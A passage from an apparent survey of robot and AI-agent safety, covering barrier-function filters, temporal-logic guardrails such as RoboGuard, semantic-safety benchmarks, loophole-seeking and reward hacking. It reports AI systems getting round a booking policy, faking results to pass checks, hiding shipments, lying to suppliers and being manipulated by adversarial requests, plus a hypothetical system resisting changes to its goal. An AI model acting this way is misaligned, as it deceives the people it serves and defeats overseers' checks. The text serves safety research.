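- The simulator uses simplified shapes for contact, which can extend beyond the visible objects. Touching one of these invisible edges could disturb the arm so much that it no longer followed the commanded speeds.

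Only the last of these is specific to simulation. Protecting held objects matters a great deal, since the collision-free share fell to 76.7% when the researchers turned this protection off.

The filter was also tested on a real arm putting a banana in a bowl. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm completed the task twice while *h* stayed positive. This shows that the system runs fast enough to be useful, but it does not provide a failure rate. The filter calculates *h* from its own map, so *h* can stay positive while the arm hits something missing from the map. To let the arm grasp the banana, the software also deliberately clears from the map the boxes that a detector draws around the banana and the bowl, and a hand inside one of those boxes might be cleared too.

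### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of a run. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) build on its design in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. They cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and use a tracker to follow the hazard through the camera images.

The filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of simulated runs to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The runs covered six patterns of hazard motion, including one in which the hazard stayed still. The filter also raised the share of runs that completed the task without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%, while overall task success hardly changed. The test counts a collision whenever the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touches it. If only recorded contacts are counted, the filter reduced the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

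A real robot arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 1% of the time. However, the runs were not identical, because a person carried the hazard by hand. The arm completed 13 tasks without the filter and 11 with it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan are unusually clear about what these results do not prove. The mathematics guarantees safety under a list of assumptions, and the working system breaks most of them:

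| The proof assumes | In the working system |
|---|---|
| The hazard stays still. | It can move, and the tracker updates its position every fifth control step. |
| The filter has exact positions and shapes. | Cameras and depth sensors estimate them. |
| The barrier rule holds at every instant. | The filter checks it once per step, and the robot holds each command until the next. |
| The arm moves exactly as the equations predict. | The filter only approximates how a command to the gripper moves the forearm. |
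| A permitted motion always exists. | If none exists, the robot carries out the model's unfiltered command. |

Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the drop in collisions as an empirical result. The result also covers only slow hazards, which moved at 5 cm/s in simulation. At 20 steps a second, the tracker updates a hazard's position every quarter of a second, so these hazards moved just over a centimetre between updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 40 cm.

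Better perception alone would not eliminate the collisions. When the hazard moved 30 cm and stopped, the unfiltered robot collided in 46.0% of runs. The filter reduced this to 30.3% when it kept using the hazard's starting position and to 22.4% when it tracked the hazard. With the exact shape and motion from the simulator, the rate was still 18.4%. Much of that remainder must come from the other broken assumptions and from the elbow and upper arm, which the filter does not cover. Perception is therefore not the main cause of the remaining collisions here, although Hu and colleagues said it was for AEGIS.

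Tracking obstacles matters more when they move faster. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that cross the robot's path in a second and a half. Averaged over the four suites, the robot collided in 76% of runs without a filter and in 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. Their filter, KNOWS, updates every obstacle's position at each step and reduced the collision rate to 27%. They call its barrier "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate".

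### When no permitted motion exists

When its filter cannot find a safe way to move, Agarwal and Raghunathan's system runs the unfiltered command, which switches off the protection. KNOWS stops the arm instead. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Dean, Taylor and colleagues describe another common solution, a *slack variable*, which lets the filter break the rule but imposes a large penalty for doing so.

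In the earlier example, a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot can retreat at no more than 0.3 m/s. The gap closes at 2.4 m/s if the robot follows the model's command to move forward at 0.8 m/s, and at 1.6 m/s if it stops. With a large enough penalty on the slack variable, the robot retreats at nearly full speed and the gap closes at about 1.3 m/s. That is the best available response, but the filter now penalizes violations of the rule instead of forbidding them. If engineers set the penalty too low, the filter may also break the rule when a safe motion exists.

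Stopping is not always safe either. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that an abrupt stop can spill a hot drink. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for when an optimisation fails among a safety filter's requirements, along with up-to-date estimates of the robot's state and justified limits on the error in those estimates.

### Pushed into unfamiliar positions

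Even when a permitted motion exists, the correction can move the robot into a position that is rare in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes did this by lifting the arm too high over an obstacle, after which the model behaved erratically and never returned to its task. On the original SafeLIBERO tasks, Agarwal and Raghunathan found that the share of runs that avoided collisions but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with a filter that covered the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper.

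Part of the reason is that the filter looks for the smallest correction to the current command and does not plan a route. If a bottle stands between the gripper and a bowl, the smallest correction may be to slow the gripper until it stops in front of the bottle. The gripper then stays there, because the filter cancels each new command from the model to move forward.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a detour. Their software uses the model's next few commands to predict its path. If an obstacle blocks that path, the software compares a route to the left with one to the right, and the filter then solves

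minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + λ‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² subject to *ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

where *u*ᵣ points to the next waypoint on the chosen route and λ sets how strongly the route attracts the arm. The route is only a preference, while the barrier remains a hard constraint.

Compared with AEGIS, the detours raised the share of runs without a collision from 64.7% to 69.1% and task success from 62.8% to 65.0%. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 47.2% to 49.7%. That is a gain of eight runs, with 320 runs for each method, and could easily be chance. In one of the four suites, the detours made all three figures worse. The idea is sensible, but this test is too small to show how much it helps.

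### Margins for measurement error

If engineers know the largest possible error, they can build it into the rule. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that subtracts 0.15 m from every reading would again permit only 0.2 m/s when the person is 0.6 m away and the sensor reads 0.75 m. The robot then never comes within half a metre of the person, but it has to keep more distance than necessary when the reading is exact (0.65 m) or 0.15 m too short (0.80 m).

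In three dimensions, an error in an obstacle's position also changes which directions lead away from it, so the same error does more harm when the robot moves fast. Dean and colleagues include both effects in one condition:

*ḣ*(*x̂*, *u*) − ε(*c*₁ + *c*₂‖*u*‖) ≥ −α*h*(*x̂*)

Here *x̂* is the estimated state, ε is the largest possible error, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ measure how sharply the terms of the rule change with position. In the one-dimensional example, *c*₁ is 2 and *c*₂ is 0, so an error of 0.15 m lowers the permitted speed by 0.3 m/s, to the same 0.2 m/s as before. Dean and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the true safe set if the error bound is correct and there is always a motion that satisfies the stricter condition.

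As the estimation error grows, it becomes harder to find one motion that is safe in every possible case. Suppose a pillar is estimated to be straight ahead but may be slightly to the left or right. The robot should steer away from whichever side the pillar is on. A filter that requires one motion safe in both cases may leave the robot stuck in front of the pillar.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports this problem in filters that require safety for every possible position. Robots whose filters used the estimated position plus a margin tended to collide when errors were large. The paper proposes a compromise that assumes the worst case for the part of the rule that does not depend on the chosen motion and uses the estimate for the part that does. After each calculation, a quick test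 can confirm that the chosen motion is safe for every possible position, but some motions may fail it.

Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to set the margin, which made the filter faster and less cautious. This version has no proof of safety, but it guided a four-legged robot through a field of obstacles where position errors had caused collisions with a standard filter.

All these methods need a defensible value for ε. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) describes a test on a real arm whose movements differed from the equations. The filter estimated the difference and corrected for it, but the arm still broke its position limit because the estimates were slightly wrong. The paper proposes a margin that adapts during operation and covers the error with 90% confidence. The margin is useful, but about one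 error in ten may exceed it.

### Between one check and the next

The proof also assumes that the barrier rule holds at every instant, but a computer checks it at intervals and the robot holds each command in between. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that counterexamples are easy to construct. With α at 10 per second, a robot 0.6 m from a stationary person may approach at 1.0 m/s. If the next check comes a quarter of a second later, the robot is by then only 0.35 m away and has broken the distance limit, even though it satisfied the rule at the first check.

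Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, work out how much stricter the rule must be at each check to keep the robot safe until the next one. One of their simpler conditions subtracts an allowance proportional to the time between checks and to the robot's top speed. At a top speed of 1.0 m/s, a robot that checks four times a second may not approach any further once it is closer than 0.75 m. With 100 checks a second, the limit is 0.51 m.

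The allowance can prevent the robot from completing its task. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning, Breeden and colleagues found cases where an earlier, more cautious condition prevented success but their new ones allowed it. Their best conditions at least halve the simple version's allowance by calculating more precisely how the robot can move between checks. Faster checks also help, but only if the sensors update quickly enough. VLPSA's filter ran 150 times a second on the real arm, but its map of obstacles updated only 40 times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 4 cm between updates.

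### Always keeping a way to stop

Engineers can avoid many infeasible situations by shrinking the safe set. Ames and colleagues describe a method that starts with a prepared manoeuvre, such as hard braking. The robot may enter a state only if the manoeuvre would still keep it safe from there. Suppose an arm can brake at 2 m/s². At 1.0 m/s it needs 0.25 m to stop, so it may travel at that speed only at least 0.75 m from the person. The arm then always has a permitted motion, because it can brake, but it must slow down earlier than a robot with stronger brakes.

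With an inexact sensor, the robot cannot calculate exactly where the manoeuvre would take it. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) calculate a band around the predicted path that is wide enough to contain the true path, and require the whole band to be safe. They prove that a permitted motion then always exists, even with limited motors and a bounded measurement error. They tested the method in simulation. Their equations leave out outside disturbances, such as a person who keeps walking towards an arm that has already stopped.

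## Turning rules in words into constraints a robot can check

A safety filter can keep a robot arm half a metre from a person because cameras can estimate that distance. No sensor measures harm, so to make a robot obey "Do not harm anyone", engineers have to replace the rule with something the robot can measure, and the replacement may be a poor one. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a specialist in rescue robots recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law of Robotics, which forbids injuring people, because it could avoid them. The robot was actually avoiding sources of heat, so it would also steer around a radiator and might run into someone in a thick winter coat.

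### Asimov's First Law as a planning problem

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second law requires robots to obey people and the third requires them to protect themselves, except where doing so conflicts with an earlier law. In 2009 roboticists said they could not build these laws into a machine because the laws were in English, and asked "how the heck do you program that?", as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recount in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

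Fifteen years before that, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had given part of the First Law a formal meaning. In one of their scenarios, a user asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. Their remedy is a constraint called *dont-disturb*(*C*), which forbids any action that makes the condition *C* false if it was true at the start. Write *W*₀ for the starting state and *W*ⱼ for the state after step *j*. A plan of *n* steps satisfies the constraint if

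*C* holds in *W*₀ ⇒ *C* holds in *W*ⱼ, for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

For the disk, *C* says of every file that it is on a backup tape or still exists. Suppose the planner considers deleting a paper that is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give it four ways to deal with the threat:

- *Disavow* it, if the harmful effect was already true at the start.
- *Confront* it, if the action does damage only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
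- *Evade* it, by making *C* true in another way, here by copying the paper to tape.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free up space.

The paper exists and deletion always removes it, so the planner must back it up or refuse.

A weaker constraint, *restore*(*C*), lets the agent break *C* while it works as long as *C* holds again at the end. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail to search it but should compress it again afterwards. A user's order overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*, so *dont-disturb* is a hard constraint.

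Because *dont-disturb* forbids only new violations, an agent that changes nothing satisfies every such constraint, so no set of them can be contradictory. But a constraint has no effect if its condition was already false at the start. If a crane's only constraint were "nobody is under the load", it could lower the load onto a person who had been standing there from the start.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged how much they left unsolved. Their planner works only if it has a complete description of the starting state, only the agent changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. None of these conditions holds in a workshop with people in it. Weld and Etzioni also left out most of the clause about inaction. An agent that tried to prevent every accident might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for danger, and they expected users to find its interventions "extremely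 annoying". They did not define harm either, so somebody still had to think of protecting the files, write down *C* and do the same for every other kind of damage.

### Rules about order

Many safety rules concern the order of events, which *dont-disturb* cannot express. *Linear temporal logic* can. It combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot lifts", using "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and a few operators for time:

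- G *p*: *p* is true at every step.
- F *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step.
- *p* U *q*: *q* becomes true at some step, and *p* is true at every step before that.

"Never enter the room while a person is there" becomes G(person → ¬enter). "Do not lift before the area is clear" becomes ¬lift U clear.

Software can turn each formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads a plan step by step and changes state according to fixed rules. The automaton for the lifting rule needs three states:

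| Current state | What happens at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The area is not clear and the robot does not lift | Waiting |
| Waiting | The area is clear | Cleared |
| Waiting | The robot lifts although the area is not clear | Broken |
| Cleared | Anything | Cleared |
| Broken | Anything | Broken |

The automaton starts in "Waiting" and accepts a plan if it ends in "Cleared". If the robot drives up, waits until the area is clear and then lifts, the automaton moves from "Waiting" to "Cleared" and accepts the plan. If the robot drives up and lifts straight away, the automaton ends in "Broken" and rejects the plan.

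The formula differs from the English rule in two ways. Once the area has been clear for a single step, the automaton stays in "Cleared", so the robot may lift even if someone has since walked back in. The formula G(lift → clear) would prevent that. The original formula also rejects a robot that goes home without lifting anything because the area never clears, since U requires "clear" to become true eventually. The rule about the room also has a gap, because it stops the robot from entering but doesn't require it to leave when a person comes in.

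An automaton with three states is easy to check exhaustively. It is harder to decide at each step whether "clear" is true, because the robot has to infer this from its cameras.

### A person checks the formula

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) used temporal logic to constrain robots that take their instructions from a language model. A person states a rule in English, such as "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". A language model identifies the objects and events in the sentence, matches them to a fixed vocabulary and produces a formula. An expert in the logic then checks that the formula means what the person intended. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

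From then on, an automaton tracks every action the planner proposes. If an action would break a rule, the software blocks it, and a language model explains the violation so that the planner can try again. In one example, the planner proposes that the robot walk to the bathroom, but the rules require it to enter the bedroom and then the living room first. After two error messages, the planner proposes all three rooms in the right order.

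Yang and colleagues used 20 simulated household tasks with five rules each for the main experiments. They took the location and state of every object directly from the simulator, so the tests measure how well the monitor enforces rules when perception is perfect. The expert's check is the best feature of the design, but it limits the robot to rules and objects that somebody has reviewed in advance. A robot that drives into an unfamiliar building and finds a ladder, a wet floor and two people would need new formulas within seconds.

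### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, leave the writing of these formulas to a language model. Their system, RoboGuard, works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes a few general rules in English and lists the actions the robot can take, such as driving to a region or inspecting an object. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
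2. As the robot explores, mapping software builds a graph of its surroundings. The graph contains the regions it can drive to, the objects and people it has detected, and the connections between them.
3. A language model applies each rule to the current graph and writes formulas. If the graph shows a person in region 7, for example, the rule against harm might become G(¬goto(region 7)). This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot talk it into writing weaker formulas.
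4. Ordinary code combines the formulas, builds an automaton and runs the planner's proposed actions through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the code replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

The code reads a complete, finite plan before the robot moves, so it can also enforce rules about what must happen later, which Schneider's step-by-step monitor cannot. RoboGuard's instructions to the language model include the pattern G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit)) for rules against blocking an exit, and a plan that ends with driving to the exit fails. The guarantee covers only the plan, so a robot whose battery runs out at the exit will still block it.

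The pattern also shows how easily a formula can fail to serve its purpose. Read literally, it requires only that some later step is not "drive to the exit". If answering the user counts as a step, a robot could satisfy the formula by parking in the doorway and answering a question from there.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checker's output plan satisfies the formulas, whatever plan the language model proposes. They also state that safety depends on the formulas matching what the designer meant by the rules. The theorem covers the fourth step, but the third depends on a trained model, which makes some errors, and the second depends on a correct map.

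The whole system was tested by asking a planner based on GPT-4o for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit. Each test in simulation had 210 requests across indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Test | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, requests designed to manipulate the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
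| Simulation, manipulation by an adversary who can inspect the guardrail | Not measured | 5.2% |
| Real robot, requests designed to manipulate the planner | 100% | 0% |

The planner completed all ten harmless tasks both with and without RoboGuard. But ten is a small number, and most of the tasks involved finding or inspecting something, so they are a weak test of whether the guardrail is too strict for a robot that works among people all day.

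The trials on a small wheeled robot used 35 harmful requests and had no failures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% at the 95% confidence level. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result on the real robot to easier situations, because they could make the simulated scenes harder than the real ones.

In one real trial, the user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no restrictions and let the robot explore. When the mapping software detected a person, the language model wrote a formula that kept the robot away. If the software overlooks a person, however, the model writes no formula for them. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map among the system's requirements.

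The unsafe plans that got through had satisfied the formulas, but the formulas were wrong or missing. Either a rule about timing was too complicated, or the language model missed something about an object, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The checker and its theorem were the same in every case, but the share of unsafe plans in the office-building scenes varied with how the model wrote the formulas. It was 4.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step first, 12.8% when it was not, and 25.7% when it was not and its output was also more random.

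Designers can adapt RoboGuard by changing its English rules. For a robot that looks for disaster victims, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, which could have kept the robot away from the people it was meant to help, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. With these rules, the share of unsafe plans fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

### A full cup over a laptop

RoboGuard's formulas mostly say where a robot may drive. A robot with an arm can do damage without going anywhere it shouldn't. Suppose a user asks it to put a cup on a coaster, and a laptop lies in between. A geometric filter allows the arm to carry the cup over the laptop because nothing touches. An engineer who has thought of this case can forbid it:

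G(holding(*x*) ∧ full(*x*) → ¬above(*x*, electronics))

The checker then needs to know whether the cup is full and which objects are electronic. Another rule might forbid carrying a knife over someone's hand. Sermanet and colleagues add that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. They call this field *semantic safety* and say its constraints are hard to list exhaustively, while *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, calls them "innumerable".

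*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how current AI models handle such situations when they control a robot arm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, including the cup and the laptop, and counts potential as well as actual harm. In one run, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and in another, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Across six models, the share of harmful runs ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The highest figure equals ten in thirteen, so it probably comes from the physical tasks, which are too few for a precise comparison between models.

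In some of the tasks, one check before the robot starts is not enough. In one, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is putting a dumbbell in it. In another, the user has the robot move a pan that is being heated, then asks it to put the pan in their hands. Temporal logic can express a rule for the pan, such as "after heating, do not hand over the pan until it is cool", but the rule works only if somebody has written it and the robot keeps track of the heat.

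Zhu and colleagues write their safety policy in English instead of translating it into logic. They give it to both the planner and a trained *decision model*, which takes in the camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold. The checks run when the user gives the task, before each action, and before operations that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. In the cup task, the check before each action rejects the route over the laptop, and the planner has to find another.

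This is a learned guardrail with symbolic enforcement, so it offers no proven guarantee about the cup. It reduced harm for all six models while largely preserving their ability to complete tasks, and four of the models caused no harm on the physical robot. Unlike RoboGuard, it can respond to hazards that have no formula, but a person can't inspect its scores the way an expert can inspect a formula.

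Speed also limits the choice of model. In early tests with GPT-6 Luna, each check took about 20 seconds. A task such as moving a cup needs ten or more checks, which would have added over three minutes. Zhu and colleagues instead chose decision models, which are much faster because they answer a fixed question with a score and write no text.

### Robot constitutions and tests of common sense

A robot's policy written in plain English is often called a *constitution*. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had AI models generate constitutions from thousands of risky situations. The team started with photographs of ordinary rooms and hospital reports of injuries. One model proposed a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the image. The first model then suggested good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules to exclude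 the bad ones. A further process looked for cases in which the rules gave the wrong answer and used them to amend the rules.

The same material became the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result for any constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules, but the model and the people still disagreed in about one case in six. Sermanet and colleagues also found that a long, detailed constitution held up better than a short one when the model was compromised, because a short rule such as "do what's best for humanity" leaves almost every decision to the model.

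The second version of the benchmark tests separately whether models can recognise a danger and whether they can act on it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The top score was 74% on questions about how a particular action would change the risk. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

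Jindal and colleagues also tested rules about the robot's own body. Under a typical rule, each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms and the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg. The model sees a picture and must point only to objects that the robot may lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the rule. A programmer could write this rule in one line if the weights were known, but the model has to estimate them from a photograph. As with RoboGuard, structured reasoning helped. The researchers used just 200 examples to train a model to list every object, mark each as allowed or forbidden and only then answer. This model broke fewer rules than any of the others.

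Timing matters as much as recognition. The benchmark tests how accurately a model can identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an accident in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.2 metres.

Those models are more than a year old. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's newer model for robots outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It can halt a humanoid robot when a person is close and resume work once the area is clear. A model like this could supply the value of "clear" to the automaton for the lifting rule, but the model's mistakes would then carry over into the automaton's checks.

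Good scores in homes and offices may not carry over to more specialised work. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) reports that the safety performance of general-purpose models fell by an average of 32.0% in high-risk laboratory tasks, such as handling chemical reagents. In such places, a robot may do better to ask a person for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests to the software that moves the robot, and whether it calls for a person when unsure.

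## Harm that breaks no rule

A robot can satisfy every constraint its engineers wrote and still do harm they didn't think to forbid. This is more likely if the system searches for the best-scoring way to do its task. Designers usually ban an option because the system was about to choose it, so the banned options tend to score well. The best remaining option may be similar enough to do much the same damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

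### Five ways to cut refunds

Suppose an airline tells an agent to reduce what it pays out in refunds, and the agent finds five ways to do it.

| Route | Score | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete claims | 10 | No |
| Tell customers that valid claims are invalid | 9 | No |
| Demand documents that customers cannot get | 8 | No |
| Leave claims unanswered until they expire | 7 | No |
| Rebook stranded passengers faster, so that fewer of them claim | 6 | Yes |

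The airline bans the top three. The agent then leaves claims unanswered, and passengers still lose their money, although the checker correctly records no violations. A fourth ban would solve the problem here, but only because the table is short. In general, the airline has to ban every harmful route that scores higher than the best harmless one. If its staff have a 95% chance of spotting each such route, independently of the others, they have an 81% chance of finding all four. With 100 such routes, the chance of finding them all is 0.6%.

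If the approved list contains only faster rebooking, the agent takes that harmless route from the start. The drawback is that better routes have to wait for review. Texting passengers about a delay before they leave home, for example, might score 8. An agent under the three bans would adopt this route at once, while an agent with the approved list would stay at 6 until somebody reviewed it. But if the new route is to hide the refund form on the website, also with a score of 8, the agent under the bans adopts that at once too, while the approved list keeps it out.

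Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical system whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers stop it from giving people heroin. As it becomes more capable, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list, then to paying people to administer heroin, and later to advertising the drug. Each ban works until the system can think of more options. Eventually it can prevent further changes to its goal, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

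### What a check on one action misses

A checker that evaluates each answer, tool call or motion separately misses some harms, even when no system is searching for a loophole.

*Side effects* are damage to things the goal does not mention. In *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. When its programmers forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and they add a rule for each color in turn. The robot breaks vases only because it gains from working fast, and rules about colors do not change that.

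When a model causes harm by *omission*, the checker has nothing to examine. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A filter on outgoing emails cannot detect that Grok failed to send one. Engineers could require the agent to report a duplicate within two days, but they would have to think of that rule in advance.

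Harm can also accumulate slowly. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's explanation, summarised in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. This trained the models to mention them more often, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models. No sensible filter would block an answer for mentioning a goblin. The result was harmless, but a slight preference for one medical treatment over another could build up in the same way.

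*Many systems acting together* can do harm that none of them would do alone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing agents based on language models competed in simulated markets and soon reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. Seemingly innocuous phrases in their instructions changed how high the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Calvano and colleagues found similar behaviour in simpler learning programs in 2020. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. A checker that looks at one seller's price can't tell whether competition produced it unless somebody supplies the competitive price.

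*Persuasion through permitted text* causes harm by influencing what the reader does. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a discount. The model then emailed a competing supplier and claimed to be paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. The email tool worked as intended, and ordinary code cannot reliably check claims in free text.

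### When the argument applies

The argument about the nearest unblocked strategy applies only when a system searches widely, the rules have a gap and something rewards using it. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as an example with no gap. If a program may not play in the centre, it cannot find an almost equivalent square, because there are only nine squares and anybody can check them all. Forty prewritten messages are also easy to check one by one.

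A general-purpose agent with a command line is at the other extreme. Nobody can list everything it might do, so its rules almost certainly have gaps. If its training rewarded finishing tasks by any available means, it also has an incentive to exploit those gaps. LeCun's planner, whose guardrails are terms in an objective, is designed to search, so it meets the condition about search.

A narrow agent is harder to classify. An airline assistant with sixteen tools can make sixteen kinds of call, but 4,096 different sequences of three, even before anyone counts the possible arguments. Anthropic reported what this can lead to in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The company tested the model on τ²-Bench, the airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues later used for their guardrails. The policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the model found two ways round it:

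- It cancelled the booking and made a new one with different dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification".
- It upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, since only basic economy flights were fixed. It could also move the passenger back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

A guardrail that blocks changes to basic economy bookings would not have stopped the upgrade route, because the booking was no longer basic economy when the model changed it.

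The benchmark expected a refusal, so using the loopholes lowered the model's score. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to empathy with customers in difficulty, such as one who needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family. A learned tendency to help was apparently enough on its own to make the model look for loopholes. An agent that finds them for a grieving passenger may also find them for a fraudulent one who invents a sad story, though in this case the airline lost little and many people would sympathise with the model.

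So engineers cannot assume that narrow agents won't be rewarded for exploiting loopholes. They can do more about the gaps in the rules, because a set of sixteen tools and a short policy is small enough to study carefully.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Most of the evidence that models follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose comes from programming, because automated tests grade the work and a program can pass them without doing what its users need. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways coding agents do this, such as weakening a test, changing the expected output or copying a published fix.

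METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For this model, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. Its definition of cheating includes using methods that the task prohibited, so in some runs the model may have broken an unenforced rule as well as exploiting gaps.

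The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. Rogero reports that in 63% of the successful runs, the auditor judged that Claude had found a known solution instead of working one out.

Other experiments test the argument's conditions separately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, noticed that the script required only three figures and a file, invented the figures and submitted an empty file. Across the benchmark, it used shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base, but R1-Zero's later training relied on rewards. This supports the view that rewards matter, although their training also differed in other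 ways.

Removing the shortcuts, for example by hiding the grader's files, helped even more clearly. When Thaman did this, the rate of exploits fell by 88% and the models completed as many tasks as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits even with the shortcuts available, but each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so its true rate could still be a few percent.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) shows that models attempt shortcuts even when the graders are good. On 15 of 20 audited tasks, all very long programming jobs, at least one run included an attempted shortcut. None of the shortcuts earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent that found a working shortcut would also save more than half the tokens.

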